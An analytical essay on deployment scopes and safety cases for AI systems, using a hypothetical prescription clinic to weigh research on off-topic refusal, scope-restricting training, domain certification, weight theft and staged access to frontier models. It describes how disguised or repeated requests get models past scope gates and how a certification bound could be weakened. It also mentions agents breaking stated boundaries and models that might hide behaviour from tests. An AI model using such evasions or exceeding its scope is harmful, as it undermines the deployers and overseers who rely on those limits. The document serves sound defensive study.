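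The written scope also allows different readings of the trial's size. The signed proposal requires physicians to approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, whereas Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests in each group of medicines. If those groups are the nine drug classes in the agreement, Nonalgorithmic's version requires 2,250 advance reviews. A later amendment could explain the difference.

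Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and that reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small. According to Nonalgorithmic, the company has since reported 97 per cent agreement with doctors, and ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing its figures for the state. In 13 of the reviewed renewals with safety concerns, both physicians disagreed with the AI.

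At the earlier rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. During the first phase, they could stop all 65 before the orders reached a pharmacy. In the third phase, Doctronic plans to review only 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, so physicians would see three to seven of the 65, probably after the patients had collected their tablets. Many of these disagreements may be harmless. In early reports, Doctronic rated no disagreement above "minor-to-moderate" risk.

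The second phase should provide more useful evidence, because the AI will send renewals by itself and physicians will review every decision afterwards. If each of the 1,000 patients makes one request and none is harmed, Utah could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 renewals cause harm. That limit is 3,000 times the one-in-a-million rate that the hypothetical clinic hoped to demonstrate.

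## Keeping a language model inside its scope

The clinic's software can check a renewal order against a list, but keeping the assistant's free-text messages in scope requires a gate that can interpret language. The easiest gate to set up is a description of the scope in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. The developer relies on the model to refuse requests outside that scope.

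### Exam questions for a medical scheduler

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well system prompts keep a language model inside its scope. The researchers wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including a medical scheduler, a bank helper and a human resources helper. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it may do, what it must refuse, and how to resist attempts to override its instructions.

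Every assistant then received three kinds of request. The in-scope requests were 50 questions about its own job that three people had checked. The plain out-of-scope requests were 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. For the disguised requests, another language model rewrote each exam question to look like the assistant's normal business without changing the underlying question. For example, a chemistry question for the medical scheduler might include a claim that the answer is needed to complete a booking.

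The researchers ran the test in English, Chinese and Hindi on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in English on six closed ones. These are some of the English results, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B):

| Model | In-scope requests accepted | Plain out-of-scope requests refused | Disguised requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
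| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

In the main comparison, twelve open-weight models refused on average about 70 per cent of plain out-of-scope requests and 26 per cent of disguised ones. The paper concludes that all the models it evaluated remain highly unsafe in this sense, but the two best closed models did far better, so the conclusion fits the open-weight models better than the whole set.

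Even the best results would be marginal for the clinic. Unless its gate missed fewer than about 0.5 per cent of out-of-scope requests, the missed requests would cause more harm than all the renewals. In the table, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral met that threshold on plain requests, and no model met it on disguised ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also refused about 5 per cent of in-scope questions. At the clinic, that would send some 51,000 legitimate renewals a year to clinicians who expected about 20,000 requests in all.

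The exam questions are also easier to recognise as out of scope than many of the requests the clinic would get. Unlike a question about geology, "Should I keep skipping one when I feel dizzy?" is similar to a prescription renewal request. Most patients have no reason to disguise what they want, however, so the clinic's overall miss rate would depend on how many do.

The test disguised each question with a single automatic rewrite, and people who try to get out-of-scope answers could disguise theirs better. Lei and colleagues report that further rewriting got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer out-of-scope questions, but they withheld the details for safety reasons.

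One successful out-of-scope request also makes the next more likely to succeed. After a model had answered a disguised request as the human resources helper, the researchers sent another out-of-scope request in the same conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate on disguised requests fell from 69 to 3 per cent, and Mistral's fell from 93 to 29 per cent. An estimate that treats a patient's repeated attempts as independent would therefore be too optimistic. The clinic could reduce this effect by starting a new conversation after any out-of-scope message it detects, but this wouldn't help with messages it misses.

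A model's refusal rate in one setting was a poor guide to its rate in another. Qwen-3 (235B) refused 29 per cent of disguised requests in English and 62 per cent in Hindi. Gemma-3 (27B) refused 94 per cent of plain out-of-scope requests in English but only 50 per cent in Chinese. Lei and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning makes models easier to mislead, because they may reason their way to accepting a disguised request. Their English averages for the Qwen-3 models only partly support this. With reasoning, the models refused fewer plain out-of-scope requests (50 per cent, against 74 without it) but slightly more disguised ones (23 per cent, against 18). Results also varied by model. With reasoning, refusals of disguised requests fell from 17 to 4 per cent for Qwen-3 (32B) but rose from 24 to 93 per cent for Qwen-3 (30B). The clinic would have to test the exact model and settings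 it planned to use, in every language its patients write in.

An agent's scope covers actions as well as topics, and results on agents from 2026 are just as uneven. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), three coding agents proposed no out-of-scope actions once each request included an explicit scope statement. But agents in *ScopeBench* (2026) broke stated boundaries in 13 to 66 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

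### Reminding the model of its instructions

A system prompt may lose some of its influence because the user's message comes after it. Lei and colleagues therefore tried adding a short instruction after each user's message. One version, which they call P-ground, tells the model to forget the preceding text, focus on the system prompt and then respond appropriately. Its effects in English varied widely:

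| Model | In-scope requests accepted, before and after | Disguised requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% → 98.3% | 4.2% → 85.4% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 84.6% → 86.2% | 24.0% → 96.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% → 98.2% | 63.4% → 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% → 56.6% | 37.3% → 93.8% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% → 37.1% | 18.2% → 69.3% |

Adding one sentence made Llama-3.3 much better at refusing disguised requests, with little loss of in-scope answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma-3 improved largely because they refused many more requests of all kinds. The effect also depended on language, since the same sentence cut Mistral's acceptance of in-scope questions in Hindi from 67 to 19 per cent.

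Another version, Q-ground, has the model restate the user's request in its shortest form before answering, which should remove any disguise. It raised GPT-5's refusal rate on disguised requests from 63 to 75 per cent and Llama-3.3's from 4 to 37 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still accepted 82 per cent of in-scope questions under Q-ground, compared with 57 per cent under P-ground.

The researchers also tried activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs. For the medical scheduler on Ministral (8B), a small model, steering raised the refusal rate on disguised requests from zero to 39 per cent but lowered the acceptance rate on in-scope requests from 77 to 65 per cent. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies steering to models that process images so that they refuse out-of-scope questions, and reports a better balance between refusing too little and refusing too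 much than the methods it was compared with.

### Training a model to refuse everything else

A developer can train a general model to stay on one task instead of instructing it to. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of doing this in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, using models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, the scope covered six language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review and summarising news. They trained the model to refuse mathematics and programming tasks, then tested it on kinds of task it had not been trained to refuse.

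They compared five approaches:

- **System prompt:** the model receives written instructions and no training.
- **Fine-tuning:** the model trains on correct answers to in-scope requests and a fixed refusal for the rest.
- **Preference training:** the model trains on pairs of responses, one marked as better.
- **Circuit breakers:** training disrupts the internal activity that would normally lead to an answer to an out-of-scope request.
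- **Probe:** a small separate classifier reads the model's internal activity and decides whether to refuse.

| Approach | In-scope requests refused | Practised kinds refused | Unpractised kinds refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

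The fine-tuned model refused 95 per cent of the kinds of out-of-scope request it was trained to refuse, but only 28 per cent of other kinds (last column), which is worse than the system prompt alone. In effect, it had learned a denylist. A bounded scope is meant to exclude requests that nobody anticipated, so the last column matters most, and a developer who tests only on the kinds used in training would miss this failure.

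More varied refusal examples help. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning became the best method when the examples covered many kinds of out-of-scope request, but circuit breakers did better than fine-tuning when the examples covered few. Circuit breakers also withstood adversarial prompts better, perhaps because they change the model's internal activity across the whole prompt, while fine-tuning mainly changes it near the end. But they are hard to tune, and small changes in training can greatly alter the results.

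The method can also draw fairly fine distinctions, such as accepting requests to summarise news but not other texts. Most of the approaches worked with as few as 128 examples, so it would be practical for the clinic to try them. But the clinic would have to leave some kinds of out-of-scope request out of the training entirely, to test how the assistant handles kinds it hasn't been trained to refuse.

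### What a false refusal is worth

The most useful examples for the clinic would be pairs of similarly worded messages on opposite sides of the boundary, such as a patient reporting dizziness and a patient asking what to do about it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests training with such pairs on political topics, where a model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones on the same subject. Adding the pairs reduced refusals of harmless requests from 33 to 4 per cent, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 92 to 88 per cent.

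This choice depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose the clinic's training had the same effect near its own boundary. For every 1,000 in-scope messages, it would prevent about 288 false refusals, and for every 1,000 out-of-scope messages, it would add about 42 misses. At the harm rates invented earlier for the clinic, a miss adds about 1,100 times as much harm as a false refusal, so the 42 misses would do about 160 times as much harm as the 288 false refusals. The training would increase total harm unless in-scope messages near the boundary outnumbered out-of-scope ones by more than about 160 to 1. Among all the clinic's requests, the ratio is 49 to 1. The clinic might still choose the training, since patients would soon stop using an assistant that refused a third of them, but it shouldn't describe that choice as a gain in safety.

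The opposite mistake is to count only the harm prevented. In the same study, training a model only to refuse harmful political requests cut its unsafe behaviour on broader tests from 26 to 0.1 per cent. But it also raised wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that can look unsafe, from 2 to 74 per cent.

Developers can also misjudge false refusals by measuring them on the wrong mix of requests. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) develops a separate classifier for off-topic prompts and uses precision, the share of flagged prompts that are off-topic, as a guide to over-refusal. Suppose a gate catches 95 per cent of out-of-scope requests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of in-scope ones. If half the test requests are out of scope, its precision is 95 per cent. At the clinic, where only 2 per cent of requests are out of scope, the gate would correctly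 flag 19,000 requests a year and wrongly flag 49,000, so its precision would be 28 per cent.

### A guarantee for every prompt

These results all come from prompts that somebody tried, and an attacker can always try another. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) offers a mathematical guarantee that holds for every possible prompt, including jailbreaks not yet invented. The guarantee limits the probability of particular responses and doesn't depend on recognising what the user wants.

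The developer first defines two sets of responses. The target set contains everything the system is meant to say, such as answers to medical questions. The forbidden set contains off-topic responses worth guarding against. To decide what to forbid, the developer considers whether anyone would want to extract a response and whether it could do harm. Advice on tax fraud meets both tests. "The sky is blue", repeated three times, meets neither, so it belongs to neither set. A love poem is harmless, but a developer might forbid poems to avoid paying for the computing power they use.

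Emde and colleagues then define two guarantees:

- **Atomic certificate:** whatever the prompt, the probability that the system gives one particular response y is at most ε_y.
- **Domain certificate:** whatever the prompt, the probability of each response in the forbidden set is at most ε.

For example, an atomic certificate of one in a million for a particular paragraph of tax advice would mean that no prompt could make the system produce that exact paragraph more than once in a million attempts on average.

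### How VALID works

To obtain these certificates, Emde and colleagues use an algorithm called VALID, which combines two models. The main model, L, is a capable general-purpose language model. The guide model, G, is much smaller and has trained only on text from the target domain. For a prompt x, the system works as follows:

1. L proposes a response y, which is N tokens long. A token is a word or a fragment of one.
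2. L's probability for that response, given the prompt, is L(y|x). The guide calculates its own probability, G(y), without seeing the prompt.
3. The system sends the response if log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a limit that the developer chooses.
4. Otherwise L proposes another response. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

The ratio in step 3 is large when the main model gives a response a high probability but a model trained only on medical text gives it a very low one. A lower k makes the system stricter. The limit grows with N because the gap between the two models' probabilities accumulates with each token, even for ordinary in-scope text.

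The bound on any response follows directly from the acceptance rule:

- The system can send y only if log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN.
- Rearranging gives L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y).
- L(y|x) is the probability that L proposes y on a given attempt, so the probability that the system sends y on that attempt is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). If y fails the rule, the probability is zero.
- There are at most T attempts, so the total probability of sending y is at most 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

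The prompt x does not appear in the final expression because the guide does not take it as input. The bound is therefore the same for any jailbreak as for an ordinary question.

A jailbreak normally works by making a forbidden response more likely. Under this rule, raising L(y|x) also raises the ratio in step 3, and the system rejects the response once the ratio exceeds the limit. An attacker therefore has to find a prompt that makes the model likely enough to produce the response while keeping the ratio within the limit.

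### A response of fifty tokens

Suppose a response is 50 tokens long, k is 5 and T is 1, so that 2^(kN) is 2^250. The bound then depends on how likely the guide finds the text:

| Guide's average probability per token | G(y) | Bound on the response |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-8, or 1 in 256 | 2^-400 | 2^-150, or about 7 × 10^-46 |
| 2^-5, or 1 in 32 | 2^-250 | 1 |
| 2^-3, or 1 in 8 | 2^-150 | 2^100, which is no restriction |

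The response in the first row is practically impossible. If the main model gave each token a probability of one half, its probability for the whole response would be 2^-50. The ratio would be 2^350, far above the limit of 2^250, so the system would reject the response.

The bound in the last row is above 1, so it places no limit on the response's probability, which can never exceed 1. The system will accept this response whatever probability the main model assigns it. A developer wants this for an ordinary medical answer, which the guide should predict fairly well, but it is a failure if the response is forbidden and the guide happens to predict it well too.

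The number of attempts, T, matters much less. Raising it from 1 to 10 weakens each bound only tenfold, which would hardly affect a figure like 10^-46.

### Medical questions and false refusals

In the medical experiment, the main model was Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The guide used the GPT-2 design and had 184 million parameters. Emde and colleagues trained it from scratch on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. For forbidden responses, they used answers to non-medical general-knowledge questions. They also tested VALID on Shakespeare and on computer-science news, with a smaller main model, Gemma-2-2b.

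When k was set so that the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of in-scope responses, 95 per cent of the off-topic responses in each experiment had a bound below 10^-10. The domain certificate is harder to tighten because it depends on the response with the highest bound in the forbidden test set. For the medical system, a domain certificate of 10^-5 meant rejecting 15 per cent of in-scope responses.

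The researchers also measured how much the certificates reduced accuracy on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions. Llama-3-8B scored 73.4 per cent without restrictions, 66.7 per cent with a certificate of 10^-5, and 47.7 per cent with one of 10^-10. With the tighter certificate, the system lost about 35 per cent of its correct answers. In this test, the main model chose an answer in the usual way, and VALID separately checked whether it would have accepted the correct written answer. The scores therefore don't measure how well the combined system writes its own answers.

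False refusals could be rarer in practice, because these figures are for a single attempt, and allowing five roughly halved the false refusal rate at many settings. A better guide might also help. The smallest guide, with 27 million parameters, often produced bounds about ten orders of magnitude weaker than those of the larger guides.

Although the guide rarely goes off topic, a developer couldn't use it alone. On a toy sorting task, a small model trained only on that task produced valid answers about 60 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with more than 90 per cent for a larger general model.

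The proof holds for any main model, so the clinic could switch to a newer and better one. The clinic would have to measure false refusals again, and it would need a supplier that reveals the probability of each token.

### Each forbidden sentence, or all of them together

Emde and colleagues illustrate the domain certificate with a company that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one response a year from its forbidden test set. They recommend an ε of about 10^-9. At about 315 million requests a year, any given forbidden response would then appear at most about once every three years.

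But there are many ways to word the same forbidden advice. If a paragraph has 20 places where either of two words would do, there are 2^20 versions of it, or about a million. If the certificate limits the probability of each version to 10^-9, together they could still appear in as many as one response in a thousand, or about 330,000 times a year. The actual rate may be lower, but a safety case that relies on the certificate can't justify a lower figure without further evidence.

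Adding up the bounds for all forbidden responses doesn't usefully limit the chance of producing one. For responses of 50 tokens, with k at 5 and T at 1, the sum is 2^250 multiplied by the guide's total probability of producing anything forbidden at that length. To keep the sum below 10^-5, that probability would have to be less than about 10^-80. Even if the guide went off topic only once in a billion responses, the sum would be about 2^220, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

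Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the total probability of forbidden responses, because the number of such responses grows exponentially with length and nobody can precisely describe them all. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that, in general, no one can calculate the exact probability of harmful output, and looks for upper and lower limits instead. Its new method steers a model towards harmful outputs to raise the lower limit. A high lower limit could prove that a model is too dangerous to use, but a safety case needs a low upper limit.

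The domain certificate also rests on a sample. Nobody can check every forbidden response, so the researchers used the worst one in a finite test set to approximate the worst one overall. They removed medical-sounding replies such as "10 million people every year" and focused on responses of at least ten tokens. For the news experiment, they replaced the maximum with the 99.99th percentile because some of the highest-scoring texts were meaningless repetitions. These choices are reasonable for an experiment, but a real attacker would be especially interested in the responses they exclude.

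If the clinic drew 3,000 forbidden responses at random and all of them met its limit, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 responses from the same source exceed it. An attacker could still look for responses that the sample doesn't represent. For example, the attacker might ask the main model to repeat a string of characters to which the guide happens to assign a high probability, and then to give the forbidden advice. The atomic bound would still hold for the complete response, but the string could weaken it. Emde and colleagues think the attack would be difficult, since the attacker can't see the guide's probabilities and the guide would still assign a very low probability to the advice itself.

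### "Once a year"

Hiding the prompt from the guide makes the guarantee possible, but it also means the guide can accept an answer that is wrong for the question. Suppose a chatbot for tax advice tells a user that a tax report is due "once a year". The answer is in scope, so the guide should assign it a high probability. If another user asks how often to shower, the same answer may pass, although it is off topic and bad advice. Likewise, the clinic's assistant could reply "Yes, that's fine" both to a patient who wants her usual 90 days of tablets and to one who wants to double her dose.

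Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question, so that it would have to write "You should shower once a year". This gives the guide more text to evaluate and makes the response longer, which strengthens the bound if the guide gives the text a low enough probability. With k = 5 and a guide probability of 1 in 256 per token, the bound is 2^-150 for 50 tokens but only 2^-9, or about 1 in 500, for three. A one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question, like those in *OffTopicEval*, could have a bound as weak as 1 in 8.

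The forbidden responses in the medical experiment were also far from the target domain, and a gate of this kind may do much worse near the boundary. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) tested a similar ratio, which compares a general model with a version fine-tuned on in-scope text. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of out-of-scope texts, the test wrongly flagged less than 2 per cent of in-scope texts when the two kinds were very different, such as newsgroup posts and film reviews, but 67 to 80 per cent when both were news stories on different topics.

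Their own method, which uses features of the model's internal activity, wrongly flagged between 3 and 59 per cent of the news stories, depending on the topic and the model. Many of the remaining errors came from stories that fitted both categories. For example, a report on Intel's profits was labelled as technology in the data but read like business news.

Even a perfect topic check would not check what the answer says. "Take one tablet a day" and "take ten tablets a day" are both medical advice, and a small guide might assign them almost the same probability. Emde and colleagues warn that the guide may fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and they describe VALID as a way of "shushing" a model, not of aligning it.

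## Risks that a deployment scope leaves out

Some dangers come from the model itself, and a deployment scope cannot control them because it governs only one use of the model. Even if the clinic's gate never made a mistake and its assistant only renewed listed medicines, the language model behind the assistant would still be on its supplier's computers with all its other abilities, and other customers would be using it for purposes that the clinic's rules don't cover.

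### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) shows how much downstream safety depends on the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it uses with frail residents, whereas in a factory the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance. Upstream safety concerns what a model could do in any setting, such as evade human control.

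When an aircraft engine bursts, it can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Engineers call a failure with such wide consequences a "particular risk", and McDermid and colleagues suggest using the term for the theft of a model's weights and for the dangerous capabilities that frontier developers track.

They also argue that nobody can judge whether a capability is harmful without knowing the application. For example, a model that obtains computing power to run more copies of itself might be searching for signs of cancer or drawing cats. Habli and colleagues similarly argue that a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon causes harm only if the novice has malicious intent and the means to act on the advice.

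Even a claim about a model assumes some context, but if the model is stolen or public, the attacker chooses that context. A safety case for the model, unlike the clinic's, therefore has to cover the most dangerous setting anyone could realistically arrange.

### A scope for anyone with an account

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, include scope among the four components of a safety case, with objectives, arguments and evidence. They want it to state:

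- what the system is and how people will reach it, including whether the developer will release the weights
- which later changes the safety case already covers, and which require an updated one
- any other limits, such as an expiry date, an assumption that a safeguard resists jailbreaks, or an excluded use such as medical diagnosis.

This kind of scope can be far wider than the clinic's. In the sample safety case, anyone with a free online account can use the model for open-ended tasks, and an AI assistant flags suspected usage policy violations to staff. The sample limits changes to the model more tightly than it limits how people use it. It allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, and for some further training. After that, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

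The sample treats risk as unacceptable if the model has a 1 in 10 million or greater chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No operating record could show that the risk is below this threshold, because the calculation that gave the clinic three million requests would here require about 30 million years without such an event. The sample relies on an inability argument instead.

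Buhl and colleagues expect the deployment scopes of frontier models to be broad, because developers have so far released these models for open-ended use. A scope this broad makes it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. They suggest that developers may eventually have to write safety cases for specific applications instead of a general release, though better assessment methods might make that unnecessary.

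A developer that narrowed its scopes in this way would still have to add up the risks, as with the clinic's forty hazards. If it wrote separate safety cases for 1,000 applications, each with a risk just under 1 in 10 million a year, the combined risk could be close to 1 in 10,000 a year. The threshold therefore has to apply to the whole model and be divided among its applications.

### Stolen and published weights

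Anyone who steals a model's weights, or downloads them after the developer publishes them, can run the model without the software that checks orders or the classifier that reads messages. The copy still has the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but whoever holds the weights can train them away.

Suppose the chance that someone steals the model's weights is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the chance that the thief then uses the model to kill at least 1,000 people is also 1 in 1,000. Even if every approved deployment is safe, the risk from theft is 1 in a million a year, ten times the threshold in the sample safety case. Tightening the clinic's scope would not change this risk. Keeping the weights in fewer places might reduce it, but that is a security measure, and the clinic probably never holds the weights.

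The developer needs to argue either that theft of the model's weights is very unlikely or that a thief couldn't do much damage with them. If the weights are published, the developer can only argue that the damage would be limited, because anyone can download them and the copies can't be recalled.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews where established risk management fits frontier AI models badly. Safety standards rank protective measures, with a safe design first, guards second and instructions to users last, because guards can fail and people can ignore instructions. A written scope is an instruction, while a gate that enforces the scope is a guard. Removing dangerous material from the training data is closer to a safe design, and its effect would remain in a stolen copy of the model.

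Filtering training data is costly and error-prone. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that it may robustly keep models from learning complex subjects in science and engineering, but not from picking up simpler tendencies such as toxicity. If this holds up, filtering should be better at preventing help with weapons than at preventing abusive replies.

### Use inside the developer

Before any customer has a deployment scope for a model, its developer's staff test it and may use it to write code or do research. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about these decisions than about public releases. Some researchers suspect that few formal rules govern these decisions.

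A tighter scope helps more here than against theft, because the developer employs the users and owns the computers. The developer could, for example, restrict a new model to named staff and keep it away from the systems that store weights.

Evidence for such a scope is hard to find. The clinic can sample years of renewal requests, but a newly trained model has no such record, and staff use it partly to discover what it can do. Testing for dangerous capabilities also requires asking the model for things that any customer's scope would exclude. The developer therefore still needs an argument about the worst that the model, or a member of staff using it, could do during training and testing. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case could inform the decision to begin a training run, when there is no model to evaluate and the argument has to rest on forecasts.

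Ziosi and colleagues cite some researchers who would borrow practices from industries that handle dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear reactors. These researchers want policies for internal use, oversight of internal deployment decisions and some targeted transparency.

### Permitted tasks added together

Some people take antibiotics for acne for months. Each renewal may be reasonable for the patient, but a very large number of renewals could help resistant bacteria spread. The clinic's safety property concerns one patient's record, so every renewal would satisfy it. The clinic could drop these antibiotics from its list, but its contribution to resistance is tiny, so it has little reason to act alone.

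Buhl and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that safety cases may need to cover the diffuse effects of widespread use. They focus on capabilities because developers' existing frameworks do.

A shared fault can also make many deployments fail at once. Suppose 1,000 clinics use different assistants, and each assistant fails on one day in 1,000. On a typical day about one clinic is affected, and its neighbours can help. If all the clinics use the same model and it fails everywhere on one day in 1,000, the average number of failures is unchanged, but they all happen on the same day and no clinic can help another. McDermid and colleagues give the example of booking systems for every form of transport going wrong in the same way at the same time.

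It also matters whether a threshold limits risk per hour of use or per year. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Because this limit is per hour, the total risk can grow with the amount of flying. The sample threshold for frontier AI is per year, so if use of the model doubles, the risk from each use has to halve.

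Developers increasingly judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the difference between its risk and that of a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can climb unnoticed when the baseline keeps moving. If ten successive models each add 10 per cent to the risk of the one before, each increase looks modest, but the final risk is 2.6 times the original.

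Shortening the list of tasks does little to reduce these risks. A limit on quantity, such as a cap on how many clinics may depend on one model, could do more, but whoever sets it has to see all the deployments and make a hazard argument about them together. McDermid and colleagues would give that job to national AI regulators. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, for instance, could assess an AI system that plans ships' voyages, but it lacks the legal powers and capacity to consider risks outside its field. It would report problems that might affect other fields to the national regulator.

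### Misuse that fits the description

A company's security team might ask a model to find the flaws in a program, and an intruder could send the same message. A gate that checks only the message has to accept both or refuse both. The clinic faces a milder version of this problem when a patient renews a genuine prescription and sells the tablets.

Limiting who can use a model can help a great deal, but limiting the permitted topics is a poor remedy because it excludes defenders as well as intruders. Suppose 100 approved organisations each give 50 people access to a model, and one person in 10,000 would misuse it. The chance that at least one of these 5,000 people would misuse it is about 39 per cent. A public release to 100 million people would include about 10,000 people who would misuse it.

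Vetting users should further reduce the chance of misuse, though an outsider could steal an approved account. The developer still has to make a case about the most harm a single approved user could do before anyone noticed. This requires considering uses beyond the intended ones, which Ziosi and colleagues think is necessary for frontier AI. They describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature and report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

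### One model, two groups of users

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 9 June, announced two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The boundary thus depends largely on topic for Fable and largely on who the user is for Mythos.

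Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Presumably it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. As with Waymo's freeways, the boundary the company could enforce excluded far more than the problem required.

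Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It added that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, but that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably not possible at present. A safety case for Fable therefore can't assume that the safeguards will always hold, and it still needs an argument about what happens when someone bypasses them.

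Later in June, the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 "trusted" American organisations (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026). By 1 July it had lifted the restrictions on both models (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). These decisions concerned named models and classes of user, whereas Utah's agreement with Doctronic permits a specific task.

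Access has tended to widen. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this kind. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced wider access through a security product. By November, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the next version through verification programmes that the company had recently expanded, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

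Buhl and colleagues predicted this pressure to widen the scope. A wider scope brings in more revenue, and they think it also benefits society, provided the developer can still show the system is safe. So widening the scope isn't necessarily careless, and Fable came with new safeguards. But evidence from a handful of vetted organisations is a poor guide to public use, because the public will ask for different things and include more people with bad intentions. Each extension needs new evidence, and the developer gains commercially from extending the scope whether or not that evidence is good.

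### Purposes and models in European law

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 regulates uses and models separately. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions. Software for sorting job applications is one example of a high-risk system. The provider of a high-risk system must also assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, so its duties extend beyond the use it specifies. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can legally become the provider.

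The EU AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models that apply regardless of use. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These rules cover model theft and dangerous capabilities, which the rules based on intended purpose would mostly miss.

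The code of practice for these models also calls for a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues say this margin should allow for later capability gains, flaws in the assessment and safeguards that people get round, but that developers often leave it out. They also warn that companies can describe a system so that it falls into a less demanding legal category. A provider could do this more easily with an intended purpose than with a count of training operations, though the count is a much cruder guide to danger.

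### The York attempt to join the levels

The BIG argument of Habli and colleagues, short for balanced, integrated and grounded, links four arguments in one safety case. At the clinic they might divide the work like this:

| Argument | What it would cover at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Who benefits, who bears the risk, and whether the trade-off is fair |
| Whole system | The gate, the records, the pharmacy link and the clinicians |
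| Model for a specific purpose | How well the adapted model handles renewals |
| General-purpose model | Dangerous capabilities of the supplier's model, and the controls on them |

One example traces a hazard on a hospital ward to how a model was trained. A system for treating sepsis recommended abrupt changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians. The researchers changed the model's inputs, added a penalty for abrupt changes and retrained it. This reduced the rate to 8 per cent, which was still more than twice the clinicians' rate.

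Developers also have to tell the people who use a model what they learn about its failures. McDermid and colleagues would use these findings as prompts for hazard analysis. If the supplier of the clinic's model found that it tends to agree with users, for example, the clinic could ask whether the assistant would accept a patient's claim that her doctor has raised her dose. McDermid and colleagues describe this as a research problem, and say people can't do such analysis by hand at the scale and speed of general-purpose AI.

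Habli and colleagues emphasise context, but they make an exception for models that might hide their behaviour during tests or undermine oversight. They want the developer to establish with high confidence that such a model does neither, wherever it will run. The risk assessment for a particular use would follow once somebody defines that use.

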